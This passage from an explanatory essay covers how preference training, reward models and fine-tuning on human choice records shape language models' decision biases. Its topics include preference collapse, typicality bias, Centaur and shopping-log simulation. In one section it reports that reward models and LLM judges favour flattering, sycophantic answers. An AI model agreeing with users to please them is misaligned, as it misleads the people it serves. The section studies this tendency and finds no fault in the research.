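$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference training. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Now define

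$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the expression above turns it into

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The remaining sum is never negative, for the same reason as in the log-loss argument, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$, and for any two answers

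$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Preference training multiplies the model's starting odds by a factor that depends on the ratings. If raters are indifferent between a famous brand and an obscure one, and the model recommends the famous one 60% of the time before preference training, the training leaves that rate at 60%.

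Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that even a perfect reward model doesn't remove the reference model's bias. In their example, 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, but the model favours apples 90% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, this happens if the reference model already favoured apples 79% of the time, because its odds of 3.8 to 1 are multiplied by the raters' 2.3 to 1. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference model gives one answer almost no probability, and no realistic rating can bring it back. Stopping training early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

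In experiments with Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, the reference model usually gave one of two answers nearly all the probability, even when the reward model rated them similarly. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer can be millions of times less likely than a short one for reasons unrelated to its content. Two brand names of similar length wouldn't differ for this reason.

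Whether collapse is a mistake depends on the task. If 70% of customers want apples, 30% want oranges, and the shop knows nothing else about them, recommending apples every time satisfies 70%. Matching the split by recommending oranges to a random 30% of customers would satisfy only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58%. Always choosing the majority's favourite is therefore the better policy for a single recommendation to a stranger, but it works poorly for simulating a survey or suggesting ten different films.

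### When raters favour typical text

So far, the ratings have reflected only the quality of the answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also reward text for being typical. They cite well-known findings from psychology, such as that people come to like what they have seen before and that text which is easy to read seems more true. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a pretrained model gives it, and write the reward as

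$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to typicality. Putting this into the formula for the best possible model gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and only the reference probability remains, raised to a power above 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, so the power is 3. A 60/40 split becomes

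$$\frac{0.6^3}{0.6^3+0.4^3} = \frac{0.216}{0.280} = 0.77$$

or 77/23. The effect is the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to one third, except that it is now part of the weights. Uncommon answers suffer most. If three equally good products start with shares of 60%, 35% and 5%, they end with 83%, 17% and 0.05%. A product that the model used to recommend once in 20 requests now appears once in about 2,000, though no rater thought it was worse.

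To test whether $\alpha$ is above zero, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. An answer that was more typical by one standard deviation had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating, depending on which pretrained model was used to measure typicality. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65.

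Those numbers can't go straight into the exponent, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 for the average is equivalent to 0.0057 for the total. With $\beta = 0.1$, the power would be 1.057, which moves a 60/40 split to 60.6/39.4. Long answers often differ much more than that in total probability, so even this small power could matter for them. The power of 3 only illustrates the mechanism.

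It is also unclear how much of the effect is a bias, because equally correct answers can differ in quality. A well-organised answer in plain English is more helpful than a clumsy one as well as more typical, so raters who prefer it are not making a mistake. A stricter test would also match the answers on clarity and completeness.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four preference datasets and found that pretrained models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. They present this as further evidence of human taste. But agreement was weakest, at 52% to 56%, for summaries rated by people, and reached 58% to 60% on a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled, so at least part of the preference for typical text in such data comes from a model.

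If the theory holds for shopping, raters who can't tell which of two staplers is better will favour the recommendation that sounds more normal, probably the one that names a known brand or the top seller. This is a plausible cause of popularity bias, but HelpSteer contains general questions, and the study didn't test product recommendations.

### Reward models that exaggerate

The reward model can add its own errors by learning to rely on features that merely accompany good answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five such features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025): length, lists, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models trained on the same collection of ratings.

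The reward models' preferences differed from those of the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, people on average slightly favored responses with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12 between having more of it and winning), while a strong reward model clearly favored responses with more (+0.36).

Part of the bias comes from the ratings used to train the reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. They may have had other reasons, for instance because experts both use jargon and know the answer, but the ratings show only which answer they chose. The formula then enlarges the effect. Even if a reward model learned exactly that 54.4% preference, without exaggerating it, a language model trained with $\beta = 0.1$ would use the jargon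 85% of the time when nothing else separated two answers.

The reward models preferred an answer with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but in this case people liked the lists about as much. A large preference in a reward model can accurately reflect human taste, and only a comparison with people shows whether it does.

#### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users that they are right, is similar to following the crowd, since in both cases the model adjusts its answer to somebody else's opinion. The standard explanation is that raters like answers that agree with them, so preference training rewards agreement. The formula makes this plausible, because even a mild preference for agreement among raters would be enough to produce sycophancy.

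Bharadwaj and colleagues found little support for it. People chose the more sycophantic answer only about half the time, and the reward models chose it no more often than people did. But the test may have been too crude to detect the effect. In the published example, the sycophantic answer calls a simple question about exercise insightful and praises the user for asking, which many people would find irritating. The raters were also reading questions that expressed someone else's opinion, so a preference for being agreed with would show up only if they shared that opinion.

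Language models acting as judges showed the clearest preference for sycophancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time. Developers now use such judges to produce some of their preference data, partly because they are cheaper than human raters. A model trained on those judgements could become more sycophantic than one trained on human ratings. The same could happen with a preference for best-sellers, which would then resemble a human bias even though it did not come directly from people.

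### Following a model from checkpoint to checkpoint

A more direct way to locate a change is to test the same model after every stage. The developers of the Olmo 3 family made this possible by publishing each intermediate version, called a checkpoint. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used 13 of these checkpoints in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, though they tracked the variety of the models' answers rather than decision biases. They asked for 16 answers to each prompt, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and averaged the results over 15 tasks. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

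| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training and ended with similar variety, but lost it at different points. This is probably because Think's instruction tuning used reasoning written by only two other models, whereas Instruct's examples came from a broader range of sources. Instruct's tuning also started from the Think version that had already lost 62% of its variety, and it recovered part of that loss. A later stage can therefore undo some of an earlier stage's effect, at least on variety.

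No single stage of training is responsible for the biases in every model, but other evidence suggests that preference training plays a larger role. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that a measure of variety for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model fell from 22.5% before any tuning to 5.3% after preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved variety and preference training destroyed it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can also end up more varied than the human data they should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

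A model can lose variety without acquiring a bias, since some of the lost answers may be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues found that when they counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. But a loss of variety can also turn a slight preference into one that a model acts on every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some questions, the favourite scored more than 14 units above its rivals, which gives it odds of over a million to one at temperature 1 and still about 1,100 to one at temperature 2. This concentration on one option, which the study traces to the training that follows pretraining, helps to explain why so many of the tests with matched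 products end in near-perfect scores.

A habit can also come from a small amount of data late in training. Language models that write fiction often reuse a few character names, such as Elara and Elias, which are far rarer in human writing. Raising human frequencies to a higher power can't explain this, because the most common name would stay the most common and rare names would become rarer. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Hamilton and Mimno traced one such pattern, involving Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the data used to train an open model after pretraining.

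The same approach would work for shopping. Researchers could run the price audit on every Olmo 3 checkpoint, with the same products and sales claims, and see at which stage the price-equivalent of "best-selling" rises. The pretrained version would need a few neutral examples of the answer format, as Mistral did, because otherwise its failure to answer would look like an absence of bias.

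## Models trained directly on records of human choices

Several research groups have fine-tuned language models on records of people's choices in psychology experiments and online shops, because training text shows only what people write and ratings show only which answers they approve of. These models are designed to pick up people's habits, so they show what inheriting human behaviour involves.

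### From a session to training text

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned 160 psychology experiments into plain text. Each text covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what appeared on the screen and every key they pressed. In a simplified example, lottery N pays 4 points with 80% probability, lottery U pays 3 points for certain, and the participant presses U.

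The model reads the text up to a key press and gives each possible key a probability. Training then charges it the log loss on the key that the participant actually pressed:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln q(c_t \mid \text{all text before } c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the participant's $t$-th choice and $q$ is the probability the model gave it. The loss covers only these choices, so the model isn't trained to write the instructions. It also has no term for points won. Lottery N is worth 3.2 points on average, more than lottery U, but on this record the loss falls only when the model gives U a higher probability.

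### How well Centaur predicts people

Psych-101 is a collection of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Binz and colleagues used it to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and named the result Centaur. Using LoRA, they trained only added weights, equal in number to 0.15% of the original weights.

They trained it on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that aren't in Psych-101. The table shows the average log loss, where lower is better. The last column gives the score for choosing at random.

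| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Psychological model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | varies |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none | 1.61 with five options |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of $e^{-0.44}$, or 64%. The original Llama gave it 56%, and the psychological models gave it 57%. These psychological models are formulas for things like how people weigh gambles or learn from rewards. Centaur predicted choices better than these formulas in all but one experiment.

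Some of the baselines in the comparison were weak. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit such a formula to each person separately, whereas this comparison used one set of parameters for everyone. In the test with three slot machines, the formula used parameters from a task with two machines and did little better than guessing.

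The logical reasoning result is less impressive than it looks. The questions came from the American law school admission test, which has five answer choices per question. If the experiment kept all five, giving each a 20% chance would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. Fine-tuning clearly improved on Llama's predictions, but those were so overconfident that the improvement doesn't show that Centaur learned much about how people reason.

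Later evidence of transfer is stronger. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection about three and a half times as large. On the new tasks in Psych-201, Centaur's predictions improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10).

### Does it read the task?

People tend to repeat their earlier choices, so a model can predict many choices from the previous ones without information about the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that on some tasks, Centaur predicted choices better than psychological models even without a description of the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were removed.

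*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks it predicts best. Without the instructions, Centaur still outperformed the psychological models on all four. With only the sequence of key presses left, it outperformed them on two. Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with one to always answer J. A model that followed this instruction would have answered J every time, but Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices better than the psychological models did.

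Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The test with the letter J is weak evidence for this. Centaur is trained to predict what a participant will do, and the text after the false instruction showed the participant disobeying it. A person guessing that participant's next move would ignore the instruction too. Centaur also predicted best with the original text on all four tasks, so it used some of the information Liu and Ding removed.

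A broader test came from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text from 27 experiments, using eight of those models. For an experiment with $k$ possible answers, they measured how much predictive information survived as

$$R = \frac{\ln k - L_{\text{changed}}}{\ln k - L_{\text{original}}}$$

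so that 1 means no loss and 0 means the model did no better than chance. Removing the instructions left an average of 0.84. Replacing what participants saw, and the results they got, with placeholders such as "some points" lowered it to −0.12. With only the choices left, it was −0.26.

The smaller models evidently rely on the content of the experiment much more than the shortcut theory implies, but the negative scores suggest that the test exaggerates this reliance. A model that only lacked information could assign equal probabilities and score 0, so a score below 0 means that the unfamiliar text misled it. Oh and Gobet also didn't run the test on Centaur itself, so the criticism of Centaur still stands for the tasks where its critics found a problem.

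Their other results suggest that a good score on Psych-101 is easy to get. A model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants, provided they trained a larger set of added weights. On 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 models beat the best model that had not been fine-tuned.

### Predicting a choice and acting like a person

Suppose somebody plays two slot machines for 100 rounds and switches between them once. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulated player that followed this rule would never switch.

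Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur has this weakness by letting it play and adding its own choices to the text. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after round 50. People usually change machines within several rounds of a swap. Centaur responded only weakly, and in some runs it kept playing the losing machine to the end. The original Llama behaved more naturally, although it was worse at predicting the next choice in simulated records of the same task.

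In another task, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found no such pattern in Centaur. The original paper had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people in this task and earned a similar score, 54.1 points compared with 52.8 for people. The two groups measured exploration differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. A model can also match people's average score while making a different pattern of choices.

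The same problem could affect a simulated shopper. A model that predicts each click well from a real person's earlier clicks may drift away from human behaviour when it has to continue from its own earlier clicks.

### Prediction without an explanation

*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even perfect predictions wouldn't explain why people choose as they do, and that Centaur behaves implausibly in simple tests because it lacks basic human limits. Critics cited by Science (2025) noted that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. The paper and some of the researchers in the Science article still describe Psych-101 as valuable.

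Oh and Gobet accept that such models explain nothing by themselves, but suggest using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. If a simple theory predicts much worse than the model, the theory is missing something.

Binz and colleagues had already used Centaur this way on a problem close to social proof. Participants chose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of unequal reliability. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that participants counted the positive ratings and consulted the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Centaur predicted the choices better than this rule, and the cases where it did so showed that people sometimes followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A simple formula that blended counting ratings with following the more reliable expert fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

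The paper concludes that people combine heuristics rather than compute a weighted sum of the ratings. That distinction is doubtful because a blend of heuristics can itself be a weighted sum. Counting gives the four experts weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the rule that favours the best expert gives them 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the blend averages the two scores equally, its weights are 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The weighted sum that the researchers rejected had fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the data may show only that people favour the best expert more strongly than those weights allow.

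A model that explains people's choices wrongly can mispredict them when the options change. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of deciding which patient should receive a kidney. Some people consider only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. A formula that adds a fixed amount per dependent would correctly predict their choice between a patient with none and a patient with two, but it would wrongly predict a strong preference between a patient with one and a patient with five.

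According to Oh and Gobet, Be.FM (Xie and others, 2025) extends the training data from controlled experiments to the behavioural science literature. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that models of this type simulate behaviour and predict survey answers better. But the literature also describes the effects that researchers may later test these models for. As with GPT-3 and the Linda problem, a model could then reproduce a famous bias because its training data described it.

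### What shopping logs add to a prompt

Shopping logs record the ordinary behaviour of people shopping for real products with their own money. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 31,865 Amazon sessions from 3,526 people who had agreed to data collection. They converted each page into simplified web code and classified each of the 230,965 actions as a click, a search or the closing of the window. The model had to predict the next action exactly, including the words of a search or the product clicked.

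| Model | Next action correct | Score for predicting a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, prompt only | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, prompt only | 11.7% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 4.3% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the log | 16.7% | 26.9% |
| The same, with written reasons added | 17.3% | 33.9% |

The study's headline comparison, 11.9% against 17.3%, is between different models. Comparing Qwen2.5-7B with and without training on the log better measures the effect of that training, which almost quadrupled the model's accuracy. Some of that gain may be specific to these shoppers, since the study used separate sessions for training and testing but doesn't report using separate shoppers.

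The purchase score, F1, combines the share of real purchases that a model predicts with the share of its predicted purchases that are real. In the data, 13.9% of the sessions ended in a purchase. If the test sessions had the same proportion, a program that always predicted a purchase would score 24.4%, more than any of the prompted models. Training on the log produced higher scores than that, but only slightly higher until the researchers added reasons.

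Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented those reasons. It wrote a plausible motive from the shopper's actions, such as wanting comfortable clothes with high ratings. Lu and colleagues state that the reasons need not match what shoppers thought. The reasons still improved the predictions, another case of better prediction without an explanation known to be true.

Prompting a model with facts about a person seems to improve predictions much less than training does. In the Psych-201 study, adding details such as age, nationality and education changed prediction accuracy by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction.

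The training method also affects which actions a model predicts. *Customer-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning alone produced a model that predicted mostly purchases, reviews and searches, while training on recorded sessions first gave a more balanced mix. One possible reason is that a reward for exact matches favors the most common action. If 60% of shoppers leave at a given point in a session and 40% search again, a model gets the highest average reward by always predicting that they leave. Training on recorded sessions typically minimizes log loss instead, which is lowest when the model gives leaving a 60% probability and searching 40%.

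### Do general models expect people to be too sensible?

Real shoppers in the Amazon log searched 2.8 times per session on average, over seven times as often as they used a filter. The prompted models overused filters, rarely revised a search and bought too often. One shopper searched for "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling. The fine-tuned Qwen model predicted the correction, while Claude predicted a click on a product.

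Lu and colleagues suspect that developers' focus on completing tasks is responsible. A model trained to finish a purchase efficiently may predict the same efficiency from a person who is only browsing. This fits a 2024 argument by Liu and others that language models assume people are more rational than they are. The models in the Amazon study date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may predict shoppers better.

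The more recent Psych-201 study compared pretrained models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning or training in step-by-step reasoning. Instruction tuning made models worse at predicting people by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and reasoning training by 0.14. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the drop from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the newer pretrained models predicted people better than the older ones.

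This seems to contradict Itzhak and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning made several human biases stronger. Both findings can be true, because a model can share a human bias but have it more strongly than people do. Suppose 60% of people take a guaranteed prize. A model that gives this choice a probability of 99% predicts their choices worse than a model with no preference, with a log loss of 1.85 compared with 0.69. Overconfidence isn't the whole explanation, though, because it would leave the model's most likely answer unchanged, and Binz and colleagues found that the tuned models' most likely answers were also less accurate.

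Predictions worsened most in experiments on language and on reasoning. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the heuristics a pretrained model learned from text. If so, newer models would expect people to be too rational. The log loss can't confirm this because it measures how badly a model predicts people's choices, but not whether the model overestimates or underestimates their rationality.

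### Why a good predictor can be a bad adviser

Suppose that a lamp has a 10% share of purchases without a badge and 20% with one, all else equal. In a conditional logit, the badge weight is the change in the log odds:

$$\beta_{\text{badge}} = \ln\frac{0.2/0.8}{0.1/0.9} = \ln 2.25 \approx 0.81$$

As in the two-restaurant example, the expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches how often people make the choice, here 20%. Training on enough purchases therefore moves the weight towards 0.81, whether or not the badged lamp is better.

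If the shop gave out its badges at random, the right weight on a badge would still be 0.81 for predicting what shoppers choose, but zero for advising them. If the badged lamp is also worth $5 less to the 10% of buyers who switch to it, the badge costs the average buyer 50 cents. A model that chooses as people do would reproduce that loss, and training it on millions more purchases would only make its estimate of the 0.81 weight more precise.

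A model trained on purchases can also learn to ignore features that matter. If shoppers overlook a safety certificate, the model learns to give it no weight, though a good adviser would mention it. To give advice, a model needs data on how purchases turned out, such as returns or later satisfaction, which a record of clicks doesn't contain.

A shopping agent trained on human choices might well respond less to badges than the agents in the mock shop did, because people in the freelance marketplace trial responded less than those agents, though in a very different setting. It might also respond less to star ratings, which affected people's choices far less than those of most models in the ABxLab experiments.

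Image recognition allows a cleaner test because each picture has a correct answer. In *HumanDec*, Hou (2026) trained four models to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories. Two were decision models, which, like Jev, return probabilities for a fixed set of options. Hou trained one copy of each model on the correct answers and another on people's answers, including their mistakes, and repeated this with different data and random seeds to get 36 comparisons.

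Both sets of copies were trained on the same pictures, one with human answers and the other with correct answers. On new pictures from the same collection, the copies trained on human answers predicted people's answers better in most comparisons. The copies trained on correct answers were significantly more accurate in 22 comparisons, and those trained on human answers were in two.

The results changed in a separate experiment with other pictures and participants. The copies trained on correct answers predicted people's choices better overall in 29 of the 36 comparisons, and the other seven were inconclusive. This is probably because people often recognise pictures correctly, so training on correct answers helps to predict their choices in any experiment. The copies trained on human answers were still better at predicting mistakes. When a person chose a wrong category, these copies named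 the same one 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often than the copies trained on correct answers.

### What a log mixes together

The badge example assumed that everything else was equal, which is rarely true in a shop's log. Suppose the shop always shows the badged product first. Its log then records only the combined effect of the badge and the position. A badge weight of 0.81 with no position effect fits the data exactly as well as a position effect of 0.81 with no badge effect. If position is the real cause and the shop later moves the badge to the eighth product, a model with the badge weight will predict a 20% share for that product, but people would choose it 10% of the time. Allouah and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling badges and positions independently.

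Earlier recommendations also shape the log. Suppose two equally good lamps each sell to 5% of the people who see them, but the shop's recommendation program shows lamp A to 9,000 visitors and lamp B to 1,000. The log then contains 450 purchases of A and 50 of B. A model trained only on these purchases wrongly learns that people prefer A by nine to one, because the program showed A nine times as often.

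Lu and colleagues include the page in the training text, which largely solves that problem because the text shows which lamp was on offer. It doesn't show how people would have responded to a lamp that the shop never displayed. Their simplified pages also leave out the product photos. If badged products tend to have better photos, a model trained on those pages may attribute the photos' effect on sales to the badge.

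## Copying human choices that are described in the prompt

A model can copy people's choices without fine-tuning when a few sentences in the prompt describe what they chose. Researchers can therefore test whether a model draws sensible conclusions from human behaviour or just repeats it. Yechiam and Tarabeih ran such tests on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, using human choices that they thought gave the models little reason to choose the same way.

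### Two currencies of equal value

The first experiment used two invented currencies, the Tenit and the Tana, which exchange one for one. The researchers told the models that people still treat the two currencies differently and gave four examples, including that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. They swapped the names in half of the sessions. Each model then chose between a sure amount and a lottery with an equal chance of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. The sure amount was 10, 8 or 5 units of either currency.

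When the sure amount was 10, 37.5% of sessions followed people's preference by taking the sure money in the favoured currency but not in the other. When the sure amount was 5, which halves the expected payoff, 17.0% still did.

The 17.0% is better evidence of a mistake than the 37.5%, which could just reflect how ties are broken. Suppose a Tenit is worth $v$ Tanas to whoever is choosing. The lottery is then worth $5v + 5$ Tanas on average, and 10 sure Tenits are worth $10v$. These are equal at the official exchange rate, so anyone who likes Tenits even slightly better should take the 10 Tenits. Taking 8 Tenits makes sense only if $v$ is above 5/3, a much stronger preference than the examples show. But 5 Tenits are worth $5v$, which is less than $5v + 5$ for every value of $v$, so even a model that had fully adopted people's taste for Tenits would turn them down, unless it also strongly disliked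 risk.

### When a choice reveals almost nothing

In the second experiment, people always chose the larger amount: 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, 28 over 26, 111 over 109 and 413 over 407. Someone with no preference between the currencies would make all four choices, but so would someone who valued a Tana 1% more than a Tenit, because 407 Tanas would be worth only about 411 Tenits to them. The choices rule out only a preference for Tanas of more than about 1.5%.

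The models favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as before. The effect was 0.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 or 0.82 in the first experiment (the paper reports both figures). In every session, GPT-4o described the choices in its written answer as a preference for the chosen currency.

Yechiam and Tarabeih call the models' behaviour completely at odds with logical inference, but their prompt makes it more reasonable than that. The prompt still said that people "tend to treat them differently" and introduced the four choices with "specifically". If people do treat the currencies differently, and don't prefer Tanas by more than 1.5%, they probably prefer Tenits. The examples would also be odd if the currency didn't matter, since everybody would take 28 of something over 26 of its equivalent. Human readers might well have drawn the same conclusion, but the study didn't test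 any.

Still, correctly guessing what people prefer doesn't give a model a reason to prefer the same thing. The prompt described the currencies as equal and then asked for the model's "own preferences" between them, and taking 5 Tenits would be a poor choice regardless of what people prefer.

Word order may explain part of the effect. The chosen currency came first in all four examples and in the description of the lottery. Swapping the names between sessions doesn't correct for this, because the currency people chose was still mentioned first. A cleaner test would leave out the sentence about different treatment and mention the rejected currency first in half of the examples, as in "people turned down 26 Tanas for 28 Tenits".

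### Borrowed loss aversion

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The loss-aversion parameter, $\lambda$, measures how much more. A person accepts an even chance of winning $G$ or losing $L$ if $G$ is greater than $\lambda L$. Losses and gains count equally at $\lambda = 1$, while a person with $\lambda = 2$ accepts an even chance of losing \$3 only if they could win more than \$6.

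For the third experiment, the researchers made up a study in which people could accept or reject six coin-toss bets. Each bet paid $6 on one side of the coin and lost between $2 and $7 on the other. In one version of the prompt, most participants rejected any bet with a possible loss of $4 or more. In the other, most accepted every bet except the one with a $7 loss. The prompt described the study as either "very large", with 10,583 people, or "very small", with 43. The models then decided on the same six bets.

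The researchers estimated $\lambda$ from the largest loss a model accepted, $L_a$, and the smallest it rejected, $L_r$:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{6}{L_r} + \frac{6}{L_a}\right)$$

A model that accepts a $4 loss but rejects a $5 loss scores $(6/5 + 6/4)/2 = 1.35$. A model that maximises its average winnings accepts the $5 loss, rejects the $7 loss, and may accept or reject the even bet of $6 against $6. It scores 1.10 if it rejects the even bet and 0.93 if it accepts, so an average score between those two values is not evidence of bias in either direction.

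The fourth experiment replaced the invented study with the abstract of a real meta-analysis, a paper that pools the results of many studies. One, by Brown and others, puts people's average $\lambda$ at 1.96. Another, co-written by Yechiam, reanalysed the same data and found a $\lambda$ of only 1.07 for bets with equal-sized gains and losses. GPT-4o also received the full papers in a separate run. In the table, the "exact copying" column gives the score a model would get by taking the majority's decision on each bet, or by applying the paper's $\lambda$ to it.

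| Text in the prompt | Exact copying | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious participants, 10,583 people | 1.75 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Cautious participants, 43 people | 1.75 | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Bold participants, 10,583 people | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Bold participants, 43 people | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| No paper | none | 1.09 | not given |
| Abstract reporting 1.96 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
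| Abstract reporting 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Full paper reporting 1.96 | 1.75 | 1.52 | not tested |
| Full paper reporting 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.08 | not tested |

Qwen's scores are almost exactly what it would get by repeating the majority's decision on each bet. They moved much less when the prompt contained only an abstract, which gave Qwen no decisions to repeat. GPT-4o, by contrast, followed the invented participants only partly, but when the abstract reported a $\lambda$ of 1.96, it scored about what a person with that $\lambda$ would. "Mimicry" may therefore cover two different processes, copying a list of answers and acting out a described character.

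Yechiam and Tarabeih describe GPT-4o's score of 1.09 without a paper in the prompt as a very minor loss-aversion bias. But a model that maximises its winnings and turns down the even bet would get the same score, so there may have been no bias at all. The description of the participants affected GPT-4o more on the bet with a $5 loss than on the even bet, where copying them doesn't reduce average winnings. Yechiam and Tarabeih attribute this difference to a slight loss aversion that GPT-4o already had. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o usually rejects the even bet anyway, since it is worth nothing on average, so reading about cautious participants could make it only a little more cautious.

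### Did the number of participants matter?

The size of the invented study made no significant difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih take this to show that the models copy without statistical reasoning, since 43 people may not represent the population. Whether 43 is too few depends on the bet. When 75% of 43 people reject the even bet, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so most of the population would almost certainly reject it too. When 60% reject the bet with a $5 loss, the margin is about 15 points, so most of the population could in fact accept it. A careful reader would trust the smaller study less on that bet, where GPT-4o's copying was strongest.

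But a model that treated the text as a description of a character to play would also ignore the sample size, because the number of people the character represents doesn't affect how to play it. The prompt gave all the odds and amounts, so the participants' decisions added no information about the bets. Winning money was therefore no reason to copy them, whether there were 43 participants or 10,583.

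### An instruction that may ask for imitation

Before each abstract, the researchers told the model to answer "using *only* the information provided below". The abstract describes how heavily people weigh losses but contains no information about the six bets. A model that obeys the instruction can do little except apply that weight, so GPT-4o's 1.79 may partly reflect the instruction. The instruction may be why the abstracts had any effect, but it can't explain why different abstracts produced different scores, because it came before all of them.

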